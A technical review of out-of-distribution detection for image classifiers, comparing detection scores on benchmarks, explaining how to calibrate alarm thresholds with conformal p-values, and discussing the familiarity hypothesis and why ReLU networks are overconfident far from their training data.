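Yang, Kim and Bahk compared CORE with 16 earlier scores on five combinations of network and training set, using eight OOD datasets for each. The table gives the average AUROC for CORE and 11 of the earlier scores. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the similarity to the nearest training images, and ComboOOD adds Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances.

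| Score | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, Swin-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 | 0.792 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
| k-NN | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 | 0.727 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
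| Mahalanobis++ | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.836 |
| ReAct | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.818 | 0.867 | 0.822 |
| ASH | 0.808 | 0.774 | 0.837 | 0.368 | 0.534 | 0.664 |
| SCALE | 0.814 | 0.781 | 0.867 | 0.710 | 0.850 | 0.804 |
| ViM | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.896 | 0.816 |
| NNGuide | 0.815 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.800 | 0.888 | 0.830 |
| ComboOOD | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.767 | 0.712 | 0.817 | 0.805 |
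| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.849 |

ASH and k-NN failed on ViT-B/16 for different reasons. ASH does not suit the network's negative activations, while k-NN failed mainly because it had only 1% of the ImageNet training images. With all of them, k-NN performed similarly on both networks, reaching 0.795 on the ResNet-50 and 0.778 on ViT-B/16.

CORE has the highest average, but the test comes from the CORE paper. CORE ties with SCALE on the ResNet-50 and beats Mahalanobis++ by only 0.002 on ViT-B/16. Its lowest result of the five is 0.808, practically the same as the 0.809 for Mahalanobis++. ComboOOD has the best average FPR95, at 58.7% compared with 59.2% for CORE, but its AUROC on ViT-B/16 is low.

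### Rankings by distance from the training data

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier examined how the best score changes as unfamiliar images become less like the training data. They tested 22 scores on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 regrouped into 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. For each combination, they identified the scores that were statistically tied for first. The table lists the scores that appeared most consistently in these top groups.

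| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on familiar images | GEN, maximum probability | GEN, maximum probability |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent leader |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM uses the angle between an input's features and a typical direction for its class. Kernel PCA reconstruction error measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features, including curved ones, reproduce the input's features. pNML estimates how easily the last layer could be refitted to give the input any label.

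On VGG-13, the best scores change from logit-based to feature-based as the images get further from the training data. On the transformer, different scores are best at each distance. The usual division into near and far hides some of these differences. With CIFAR-100 and the transformer, eight scores tied for best on the combined far group. When that group was split into mid and far, kernel PCA reconstruction error was best on the mid group, and the residual and ViM were best on the far group.

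Filtering the features can also change which score is best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the directions in which training features vary most. On VGG-13, using the same directions for every class improved CTM, fDBD and NNGuide in 70% to 80% of comparisons. On the transformer, using directions specific to the predicted class improved GradNorm in 25 of 32 comparisons.

### Predicting the best score from the features

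A ranking by distance is hard to use because nobody knows in advance how far the unfamiliar inputs will be from the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore tried to use the network alone to predict which detectors would work well. They measured how closely each network approached neural collapse, the arrangement in which classes form tight, evenly spaced clusters. They fitted a simple model on the VGG-13 networks and used it to choose a shortlist of detectors for each of several ResNet-18 networks.

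The shortlists contained about eight of the 22 scores. The table shows the gap in AUGRC, the average rate of undetected errors, between each choice and the best available score, in the paper's units. Lower is better.

| Choice | Near-OOD | Mid-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always CTM | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Shortlist from the network's features | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

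The paper emphasises the improvement over CTM, the best single choice, which ranges from 55% to 80%. But a random shortlist also beats CTM, so part of that improvement comes from allowing eight choices instead of one. Random shortlists are a fairer comparison, and the features still help in that comparison. The user must then test the shortlisted scores in some way to find the best one.

The method did not work on other kinds of network. Its shortlists did about as well as random ones on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers. For now, it is mainly useful for choosing between detectors on a convolutional network similar to those used to fit the model.

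### Agreements and conflicts between the studies

Across the studies, logit-based scores are relatively strong on near-OOD images when the network is convolutional. Yang, Kim and Bahk found this on the ResNet-50, where SCALE reached 0.720 on SSB-hard and Mahalanobis++ only 0.590. On textures, Mahalanobis++ scored higher, at 0.986 to 0.915. The pattern does not extend to transformers. On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis++ beat energy on NINCO, 0.845 to 0.778, and roughly matched it on SSB-hard.

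Krumpl and colleagues recommend k-NN for its stability, but it had the second-worst ImageNet result in the CORE table. The amount of stored data explains much of this apparent disagreement, because Krumpl and colleagues used the ImageNet training split rather than a 1% sample. The test images also differ. Two of the four categories in Krumpl and colleagues' tests consist of digits, clothing and synthetic images, and k-NN averaged 0.879 over all four.

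How competitive Mahalanobis++ is depends on the size of the dataset. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found it much more competitive on ImageNet than on small images. The CORE results are consistent with this, since ComboOOD clearly beats Mahalanobis++ on CIFAR-100 but loses to it on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues did not test Mahalanobis++, so their study doesn't show how it responds to changes in the training recipe alone.

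Different measures can also change a ranking. Krumpl and colleagues calculated separate AUROCs for familiar images with correct and incorrect labels:

| Score | Correctly labelled ID against OOD | Wrongly labelled ID against OOD | Correctly against wrongly labelled ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| k-NN | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

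Maximum probability ranks first if the test includes only ID images that the network classifies correctly. If the test includes all ID images and the network's accuracy is 76%, maximum probability ranks last, at about 0.85, compared with about 0.88 for k-NN and 0.90 for GRAM. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave misclassified ID images out of their OOD tests, which favours scores based on the classifier's confidence.

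### Compressing the network to low precision

Networks on phones and other small devices often use 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, a change called quantisation. Each weight or activation can then take only 256 values. Neither Krumpl and colleagues nor Yang, Kim and Bahk describe a quantised network, so the effects below are inferred from the formulas, not from experiments.

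Rounding the logits has little effect on the energy score. If the logits are rounded to the nearest 0.1, each logit changes by at most 0.05, and so do the maximum logit and the energy score. Rounding in earlier layers can cause larger errors, which depend on the network.

Softmax probabilities are more vulnerable to rounding, as the earlier 32-bit example showed. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, any probability above about 0.99976 rounds to 1. Keeping the logits and computing the logarithm of the top probability from them at higher precision avoids this problem.

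Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to rounding because it magnifies directions in which familiar features hardly vary. Rounding features to steps of 0.1 adds a variance of about 0.1² / 12, or 0.0008, in every direction. Suppose the original variance in one direction was 0.0001:

- With the old covariance matrix, rounding alone adds about 8 to the squared distance of a typical familiar image, in that one direction. The detector may then flag many familiar images.
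- With a new covariance matrix, that problem disappears, but the detector loses sensitivity. A deviation of 0.05 used to contribute 25 to the squared distance and now contributes about 2.7.

Anyone who quantises a network should recompute the detector's statistics from the quantised features and test the detector again. For k-NN, storing the reference features as 8-bit numbers would cut their size from 105 MB to about 26 MB for a 1% ImageNet sample.

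### A decision procedure

1. Decide what the detector is for. If it should catch wrong labels on familiar images, use maximum probability or GEN. Both Krumpl and colleagues and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that confidence scores do this well, while GRAM was at chance. The remaining steps are for finding new classes.

2. Check the penultimate activations on a few thousand familiar images, and look up the training recipe. If no activations are negative and the recipe is close to the original ResNet-50 one, SCALE and ReAct are good candidates, with AUROCs of 0.867 and 0.862 in the CORE comparison. If the recipe used MixUp, CutMix or similar regularisation, avoid relying on either. If activations can be negative, rule out ASH and the original SCALE.

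3. Find out what training data is available.
   - With about a dozen labelled images per class or more, start with Mahalanobis++ on a large dataset such as ImageNet. It has support from its authors' tests on 44 networks and from two later comparisons by other groups. CORE did slightly better on average, but only its authors have reported that result. For a small convolutional network, add CTM or fDBD as candidates.
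   - With only unlabelled images, try ReAct or Ranked Activation Shift on a transformer. ReAct had the lowest FPR95 of all 17 scores on ViT-B/16, at 57.7%. Use k-NN only with a large sample.
   - With no training data, use energy or maximum logit. If only probabilities are available, use GEN. On a network with negative activations, the absolute-value version of SCALE is another option.

4. Check the cost. On a ResNet-50, energy and activation shaping add less than 0.001 milliseconds per image, as CORE does, while GradNorm takes about 1 millisecond because it needs a backward pass. Only k-NN and the gradient methods are likely to be too slow, but a 32 MB covariance matrix may be too large for a small device.

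5. Consider which unfamiliar inputs are likely. For new classes that resemble the old ones, prefer a logit-based score or SCALE on a convolutional network, and Mahalanobis++ on a transformer. For odd textures or images from another domain, prefer a feature-based score on either. If nobody can say what will turn up, choose a detector with a good worst result. Among the scores in the CORE comparison, that means Mahalanobis++ or CORE.

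6. Test two or three candidates on the actual network, including energy or maximum probability as a baseline. Use images from the intended setting if possible, or leave some classes out of training as described in the previous section. Repeat the test whenever the network changes, because even a new training recipe that raises accuracy can turn a good detector into a poor one.

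## Setting the alarm threshold

Turning a score into a detector requires choosing a threshold λ below which inputs are flagged. Benchmarks are little help in choosing it, because AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold and OpenOOD sets its FPR95 threshold using OOD test images, which aren't available at deployment. Gursoy and Mansard recommend setting the threshold from held-out ID data.

### Calibrating on familiar data

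1. Set aside familiar images that played no part in training the classifier, computing the detector's statistics or choosing its settings.
2. Run them through the detector and sort their scores.
3. Take the 5th percentile as λ. With 1,000 images, this is about the 50th lowest score.
4. Flag every new input that scores below λ.

The detector should then flag about 5% of familiar inputs. This rate is only a convention, and the same steps work for 1% or 10%.

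Training images are unsuitable for setting the threshold because the network has already fitted them, so they tend to look more familiar than new images of the same kind. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that detectors calibrated on training data flagged 1.94 times as many familiar inputs as intended. At that ratio, a detector set to flag 5% of familiar inputs would flag nearly 10%.

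The number of held-out images also matters, because the 5th percentile of a small sample can be far from the true one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, give the distribution of the resulting false-alarm rate, a Beta distribution that depends only on the sample size and the target. For a target of 5%, it implies these ranges:

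| Held-out images | False-alarm rate in 95% of cases |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

To check the formula, they split 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and measured the false-alarm rate that each set's threshold produced on the other images. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

### Conformal p-values

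A conformal p-value expresses a score as a rank among the held-out scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define it for n held-out images as

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at or below S(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector flags an input x if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. For example, if 29 of 999 held-out images score no higher than x, then p(x) = (29 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.03, and the detector flags x at α = 0.05.

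If the new input comes from the same source as the held-out images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the lowest 50. This holds for any score, whatever its distribution, and ties can only make false alarms rarer. The rule is almost the same as the 5th-percentile threshold, with a small correction for sample size. With fewer than 19 held-out images, p is always above 0.05, so the detector would flag nothing at that level.

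The 5% bound is an average over possible calibration sets, and as the table shows, an unlucky set can give a higher rate. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that hold for a given calibration set with a chosen probability. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for a cut-off with this kind of guarantee. With 1,000 held-out images, flagging only inputs with p below about 0.041 keeps the false-alarm rate under 5% with 90% probability.

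Both versions assume that future familiar inputs resemble the held-out ones. If the held-out photographs come from one camera and the system later uses another, the bound no longer applies.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any OOD inputs. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy the bound by flagging 5% of familiar inputs, but it would also flag only 5% of OOD inputs. How many OOD inputs a detector catches depends on how well its score separates them from familiar ones.

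Unnoticed OOD images in the calibration set usually make a detector flag too few inputs, according to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025). Suppose 20 of 1,000 held-out images are OOD and have the lowest scores. The lowest 50 scores then include only 30 familiar images, so the detector flags about 3% of familiar inputs instead of the intended 5% and misses more OOD inputs.

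### Checking each class

A detector with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% can have a rate of 1% for one class and 30% for another. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes such a case in tissue images. A single threshold that accepted 99% of all scores rejected almost no healthy tissue but a significant fraction of the known kinds of abnormal tissue. The paper instead uses a separate percentile for each predicted class. The detector has to use the predicted class because the true class is unknown when it runs.

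The same idea works for other groupings. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) gives a constructed example for systems that draw boxes around objects. The average distance from the training data is 10 for familiar small boxes and 0 for familiar large ones, and OOD boxes are 2 farther out in each group. A single threshold finds no OOD objects among the large boxes, because large OOD boxes are still closer to the training data than small familiar ones. Comparing each box only with others of its size raises the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.92.

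Setting a separate threshold for each class takes much more data than setting one for all classes. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, which gives a range of 0.5% to 10.6% for a class's false-alarm rate under the Beta distribution. With so few images, it is safer to group similar classes, or to keep one threshold and look for classes with unusually many false alarms.

### Most alarms can be false

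The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags. Someone reviewing the alarms will care more about the share of alarms that are right, which also depends on how common OOD inputs are.

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and has an FPR95 of 60%, so it catches 40% of OOD inputs. The table shows the outcomes for 10,000 inputs.

| | 1% OOD | 10% OOD |
|---|---|---|
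| Familiar inputs | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| OOD inputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 495 | 450 |
| True alarms | 40 | 400 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 7.5% | 47% |
| OOD inputs accepted | 60 | 600 |

Both columns use the same detector and threshold. When OOD inputs are rare, about 12 of every 13 alarms are false. When they are ten times as common, nearly half of the alarms are correct, but ten times as many OOD inputs go undetected. An FPR95 of 60% isn't unusually bad. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) cites values from 60% to 96% on the OpenOOD benchmark.

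If 1% of inputs are OOD and the detector catches 40% of them, it can flag only about 0.4% of familiar inputs if half of its alarms are to be correct. A stricter threshold alone rarely achieves this, because the detector then also catches fewer OOD inputs.

Bates and colleagues show how to limit the share of false alarms among flagged inputs directly when inputs arrive in batches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among them at or below q. Flagging 40 of 10,000 inputs with q = 10% requires the 40th smallest p-value to be at most 0.0004. A p-value that small requires at least 2,499 held-out images, and the flagged inputs must score below nearly all of them. If OOD inputs overlap with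 familiar ones, the procedure may flag nothing.

### Plankton counts

Ecologists use image classifiers to estimate how common each kind of plankton is in a water sample. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, studied how the threshold affects these estimates. For each of three collections of plankton images, they trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen DINOv2 network. They left some kinds of plankton, and debris such as bubbles and fibres, out of training to serve as OOD data. They then drew simulated samples of 500 images with different mixtures of familiar and OOD images.

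The error measure compares the true share of each class with the estimated share, counting all flagged images as one "unknown" class. It adds up the absolute differences and halves the total. If a sample is 50% copepods, 40% water fleas and 10% unknown, and the estimate is 30%, 30% and 40%, the error is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 2, or 0.3.

The table shows the average error with maximum softmax probability as the score. ZooScan and IFCB are instruments that image marine plankton, and ZooLake contains freshwater plankton. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of OOD images caught.

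| Rule for choosing the threshold | ZooScan | IFCB | ZooLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of familiar images | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.121 |
| Maximise F1 for detecting OOD images | 0.498 | 0.271 | 0.153 |
| Catch 95% of OOD images | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.522 |

Since the score is the same in every row, the differences come from the threshold alone. On ZooScan, the score had an AUROC of 0.916, yet the F1 threshold accepted only 43% of familiar images, so common species would seem to have declined. A threshold that is too lenient accepts unfamiliar images, and the resulting errors are also systematic. The ZooScan classifier mostly labelled bivalves as gastropods, so a sample full of bivalves would look like a bloom of gastropods.

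Chen and colleagues also chose a threshold by minimising the error on simulated validation samples. This reduced the error from 0.135 to 0.118 on ZooScan and from 0.154 to 0.142 on IFCB, but made almost no difference on ZooLake. The method requires OOD examples in realistic proportions. In one test, the validation samples contained about 10% OOD images and the test samples about 71%, and the chosen threshold did not transfer well. Setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images was a reasonable fallback that needed no OOD data.

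### Internet traffic

In a study of internet traffic, the threshold changed which detector was better. Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (*Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, 2025) trained small convolutional networks on the size and direction of 100 successive packets. One network separated malicious from benign traffic, and its OOD data came from other malware collections. Another recognised eight kinds of benign traffic, and its OOD data came from a different traffic collection. Adding the OOD traffic reduced accuracy from 98% to 73% on the first task and from 94% to 74% on the second.

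GradBP flags inputs that would produce a large gradient in the penultimate layer. A comparison of GradBP with ODIN fixed the rejection rate, which is the share of all inputs flagged, rather than the share of familiar inputs accepted. Each cell shows the share of OOD inputs caught, then the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged.

| Rejection rate | Malware task, ODIN | Malware task, GradBP | Eight-class task, ODIN | Eight-class task, GradBP |
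|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31%, 3% | 30%, 3% | 21%, 7% | 20%, 7% |
| 30% | 66%, 18% | 82%, 12% | 70%, 20% | 59%, 22% |
| 50% | 75%, 41% | 98%, 33% | 92%, 39% | 84%, 41% |

At a rejection rate of 10%, the two detectors are practically tied on both tasks. At 30%, GradBP is clearly better on the malware task and ODIN is clearly better on the other. The usual threshold, which flags 5% of familiar inputs, would give a rejection rate close to 10%, where the choice of detector hardly matters.

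The kind of error matters too. At a rejection rate of about 30% on the malware task, ODIN missed 661 OOD inputs, and the classifier labelled 659 of them benign. GradBP missed 362, 193 of which were labelled benign.

These rejection rates suit a test with many OOD inputs. Judging by the figures, OOD inputs made up about a quarter of the malware test. If they were only 1% of real traffic, the threshold that gave GradBP a 30% rejection rate in the test would still catch 82% of them, but only about 6% of its alarms would be for OOD inputs.

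### Costs and flagged inputs

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the earlier example with 1% OOD inputs, the detector raises 535 alarms and catches 40 OOD inputs. If a person reviews every alarm, the detector is worth using only if missing an OOD input is more than 535/40, or about 13, times as bad as having to do a review. With 10% OOD inputs, the detector raises 850 alarms and catches 400 OOD inputs, so the ratio falls to about 2.

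Raising the threshold λ produces more alarms, and the extra alarms are worth reviewing as long as enough of them are right. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a review, at least one in 20 of the extra alarms should be right. Overall precision is misleading here because correct alarms on the lowest-scoring inputs can keep it high even if the last hundred alarms added are all false.

A system can respond to an alarm without human review. A plankton survey can count flagged images as unknown, while a malware filter might hold a connection until a slower check finishes. If reviewers can handle only 200 alarms a day, they can start with the lowest scores, but the system still needs a default way to handle the rest.

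Reviews also produce labels that can improve the threshold. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* uses expert labels to adjust the threshold during deployment while limiting the share of OOD inputs accepted. *ASAT* (2025) also updates the score. Its guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the kinds of OOD input stay the same. Reviewers must also check some accepted inputs, because the OOD inputs that the detector misses are never flagged.

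### When familiar data change

A threshold can become outdated even if no new classes appear. *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (2023) tested detectors tuned to flag 5% of benign traffic. On benign traffic from a different network, they flagged more than 70%.

A rise in the number of alarms can mean that more inputs are OOD or that the false-alarm rate has increased. In the base-rate example, raising the share of OOD inputs from 1% to 10% increases the share of inputs flagged from 5.35% to 8.5%. If OOD inputs stay at 1% but the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 8.2%, the share flagged is also 8.5%. Distinguishing the two cases requires labels for a random sample of recent inputs. Among 1,000 in-distribution inputs, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5% will usually flag between 36 and 64, so a count of 60 does not prove that the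 rate has drifted.

Automatic drift monitors raise false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), the population stability index, a common drift measure, signalled drift on nearly all of 30 days when batches had fewer than 200 samples, although nothing had changed. Making a monitor less sensitive, however, delays real alarms. In *KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitoring for clinical risk models, doubling the alarm threshold cut false alarms more than five-fold, but the number of patients scored by a degraded model before an alarm rose from roughly 1,800 to 3,400.

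Once drift is confirmed, resetting the threshold requires a new random sample of familiar inputs. Using only flagged inputs that turned out to be familiar would set the threshold much too low, because all of them have low scores. Recalibration restores the intended false-alarm rate, but the detector may catch fewer OOD inputs than before if familiar inputs' scores are now closer to those of OOD inputs.

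Letting the detector update itself is riskier, because an input it misjudges can enter its reference data and make similar mistakes more likely. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* finds that some adaptive detectors fail suddenly once contamination passes a critical rate, and that reducing the contamination may not immediately restore them.

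## What the scores assume about unfamiliar inputs

The number of OOD inputs a detector catches depends on its score, and every score relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs affect the network. The table lists each assumption and a finding that would count against it.

| Score | Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, GEN | A novel input leaves the classifier undecided between classes | Novel inputs with one dominant class |
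| Maximum logit, energy | A novel input produces weak logits | Novel inputs with logits as large as familiar ones |
| Mahalanobis, k-NN | A novel input's features lie far from the training features | Novel inputs as close to the training features as new familiar images are |
| ReAct, SCALE | A novel input excites a few units strongly, and a familiar one excites many units moderately | Novel inputs with the more even activations |
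| Attention weights | A novel input attracts an unusual pattern of attention | The same pattern for familiar and novel inputs |

Guglielmo and Masana found that the condition SCALE relies on failed in three of the four benchmark setups they checked. The assumption that unfamiliar inputs lie far from the training data in feature space can fail because of feature length alone. When Müller and Hein shrank the feature vectors of OOD images to about half their length, the Mahalanobis detector classified all of them as in-distribution. Studies of artefact tokens give reason to doubt the assumption about attention, but they did not test OOD detection.

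An assumption can also hold for some images of a new class and fail for others. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers on two concepts that are not ImageNet classes, microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art. Activation patterns varied much more among images of either concept than among images of cats, of dogs or of cars, and the classifiers spread the images over many unrelated labels. A new class therefore need not form its own cluster, and some of its images may have activations close to those of a known class even if most do not.

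### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which is that the maximum logit works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all by detecting the presence of new ones.

Suppose the "dog" logit is a weighted sum of three units that respond to fur, a snout and a tail, with weights of 2, 3 and 1. A dog activates each unit at 2, which gives a logit of 12. A robot vacuum cleaner activates them at 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a logit of 2. The detector flags the vacuum cleaner because it has no fur or snout. Its wheels don't affect the logit because training on animals produced no unit that responds to wheels.

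New features could also lower a logit by activating units with negative weights. To measure how much each effect matters, the two researchers trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and used seven others as novel classes. They blurred the object in each familiar image, left the background sharp, and recorded which activations changed. A unit that became less active was responding to the object. For 857 images of novel classes, they calculated how much each kind of unit lowered the top logit compared with its average on familiar images.

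In the image with the lowest top logit, missing activity in units that normally support the class lowered the logit by 6.23. Units that count against the class and are normally inactive when its object is present lowered it by another 1.11. A new feature could have lowered the logit through units that respond to objects and count against the class, but those units accounted for a drop of only 0.13. Across all the images, the missing support explained nearly all of the variation in the score.

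The hypothesis led to three predictions, which the same researchers tested:

- **Maximum logit should beat Mahalanobis distance,** because it uses only the features relevant to each class. Its AUROC was 0.883 against 0.597 on a split of CIFAR-10, and 0.732 against 0.515 on a hard split of ImageNet.
- **Hiding a familiar object should make it look novel.** Blurring the familiar objects lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540, so the detector could barely tell them from new ones.
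- **Training on additional classes should improve detection,** because the network learns more specific features. Adding 80 classes to a classifier of ten CIFAR-100 classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, although the score still used only the ten original logits.

The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the plain Mahalanobis score may have lost due to feature length. The researchers also found that novel images tend to have short feature vectors near the centre of feature space. Short vectors give low logits, which correctly signal novelty, but they can also give small Mahalanobis distances, which wrongly suggest a familiar image. In the CORE comparison, Mahalanobis++, which removes differences in feature length, did slightly better than the energy score on a ResNet-50 and clearly better on ViT-B/16.

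The short vectors also fit poorly with ReAct's assumption that novel images produce more extreme activations. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, familiar images had about ten activations above 1 and novel images about six, and novel images had fewer activations above all but the lowest thresholds. Guglielmo and Masana found one pattern on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet, so neither holds for every network.

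The detector also misses a novel object when the image contains a familiar one, because the familiar object keeps the top logit high. The researchers suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately.

### Later evidence on familiarity

Oh and colleagues found that novel images produced weaker activations in a vision transformer, which fits the hypothesis. These images also barely activated the features of classes other than the predicted one.

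Detectors that look for missing familiar features work poorly when an image contains something strange but its familiar parts are intact. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied images with artefacts, meaning foreign marks or objects. They labelled the artefacts in 11,355 images by colour and tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks. Most detectors were better at finding hard-to-detect artefacts that resembled the region the classifier relies on, for instance in colour, than ones that looked different. The effect remained when the colours in the images were swapped, so it did not come from a quirk of the datasets.

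Artefacts that looked less like the relevant region were no easier to detect, although they should have been if detectors responded to novelty itself. The familiarity hypothesis may explain this. An artefact that resembles the region can disturb the units that respond to that region, while one that looks quite different may leave them unaffected.

In *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) tried to measure novelty directly. They used a B-cos network, whose whole computation for a given image reduces to a single linear map. This map shows which parts of the image contributed to the output. Their novelty score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the map and the image, so it is high when the map leaves much of the image unexplained. They add this score to an ordinary nearest-neighbour score.

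They report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult benchmarks, but the average gain was small. Across the eight datasets in their main comparison, the mean AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.939 for the strongest earlier method. The largest gain over that method was on photographs of manufacturing defects, from 0.864 to 0.893. This fits the hypothesis, since a scratched part still has nearly all of its familiar features. Their method needs a special network and extra training, so it can't be added to an existing classifier.

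### Confidence far from the training data

The assumption that novel inputs leave a classifier undecided fails in a way that mathematics can make precise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident as almost any input is scaled up. The argument has three steps:

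1. A ReLU either passes a number on unchanged or replaces it with zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions, with one such function in each.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing factor α. Beyond some value of α, the input stays in one region for good.
3. In that region, each logit is α times a fixed slope plus a constant. If the largest slope is unique, the gap between its logit and every other grows without limit, and the softmax probability of that class approaches 1.

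Suppose the last region has these logits for an input (x₁, x₂):

z_cat = 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂

z_dog = 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2

| Input | "Cat" logit | "Dog" logit | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.525 |
| (20, 10) | 12 | 9.2 | 0.943 |
| (200, 100) | 120 | 90.2 | Above 0.999999999 |

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, which is almost certainly true of a trained network. A softmax temperature doesn't help, because it only divides the gap between logits by a constant. At T = 1000, an input 1,000 times larger restores the same confidence.

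Scores that use the level of the logits can identify some of these inputs, although Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique based on the classifier's output can. If the two logits are −α and −2α, the top probability approaches 1 as α grows, while the maximum logit falls without limit, so a maximum-logit detector would flag the input. In the cat and dog example, however, the top logit grows to 120 and both scores fail.

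Distance scores use the penultimate features, which also grow in proportion to α unless their slopes are all zero. Plain Mahalanobis distance therefore eventually becomes very large, and the detector flags the input. Mahalanobis++ uses only the direction of the features, which approaches a fixed limit as α grows. If a known class lies in that direction, the detector will accept the input however extreme it is.

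Not all classifiers are highly confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. When an input is far from every training example, all the logits are close to zero, and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

The theorem has limited relevance to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum. If an image's brightest pixel is at half that maximum, its pixel values can be scaled up by at most a factor of two. The theorem also covers only networks built from piecewise linear parts. These include ResNet-50 but not vision transformers, because layer normalisation and the softmax in attention are not piecewise linear.

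### When detection cannot be learned

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a better algorithm could avoid the need for assumptions, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the analysis. Both papers call detection learnable if some algorithm, using only ID training data, comes as close as desired to the best available detector as the data grow. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a given collection.

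Detection is generally not learnable if the two distributions overlap. Suppose half of all familiar inputs fall in region A and half in region B, while half of all OOD inputs fall in B and half in C. A detector should accept A and flag C, but B contains both kinds:

| Share of OOD inputs | Error rate if it accepts B | Error rate if it flags B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

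The right choice depends on how common OOD inputs are, and ID training data don't contain that information. AUROC doesn't depend on that share, but it does depend on where the OOD inputs fall. If they all fall in B, ranking A above B gives an AUROC of 0.75 and the reverse ranking gives 0.25. If they all fall in A, the values swap. No ranking is best in both cases, and the ID data are the same in both, so they don't determine which ranking to use.

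Most post-hoc detectors work with features, and the features of images from a new class can overlap with those of known classes, even though a photograph of a car is never a photograph of a cat.

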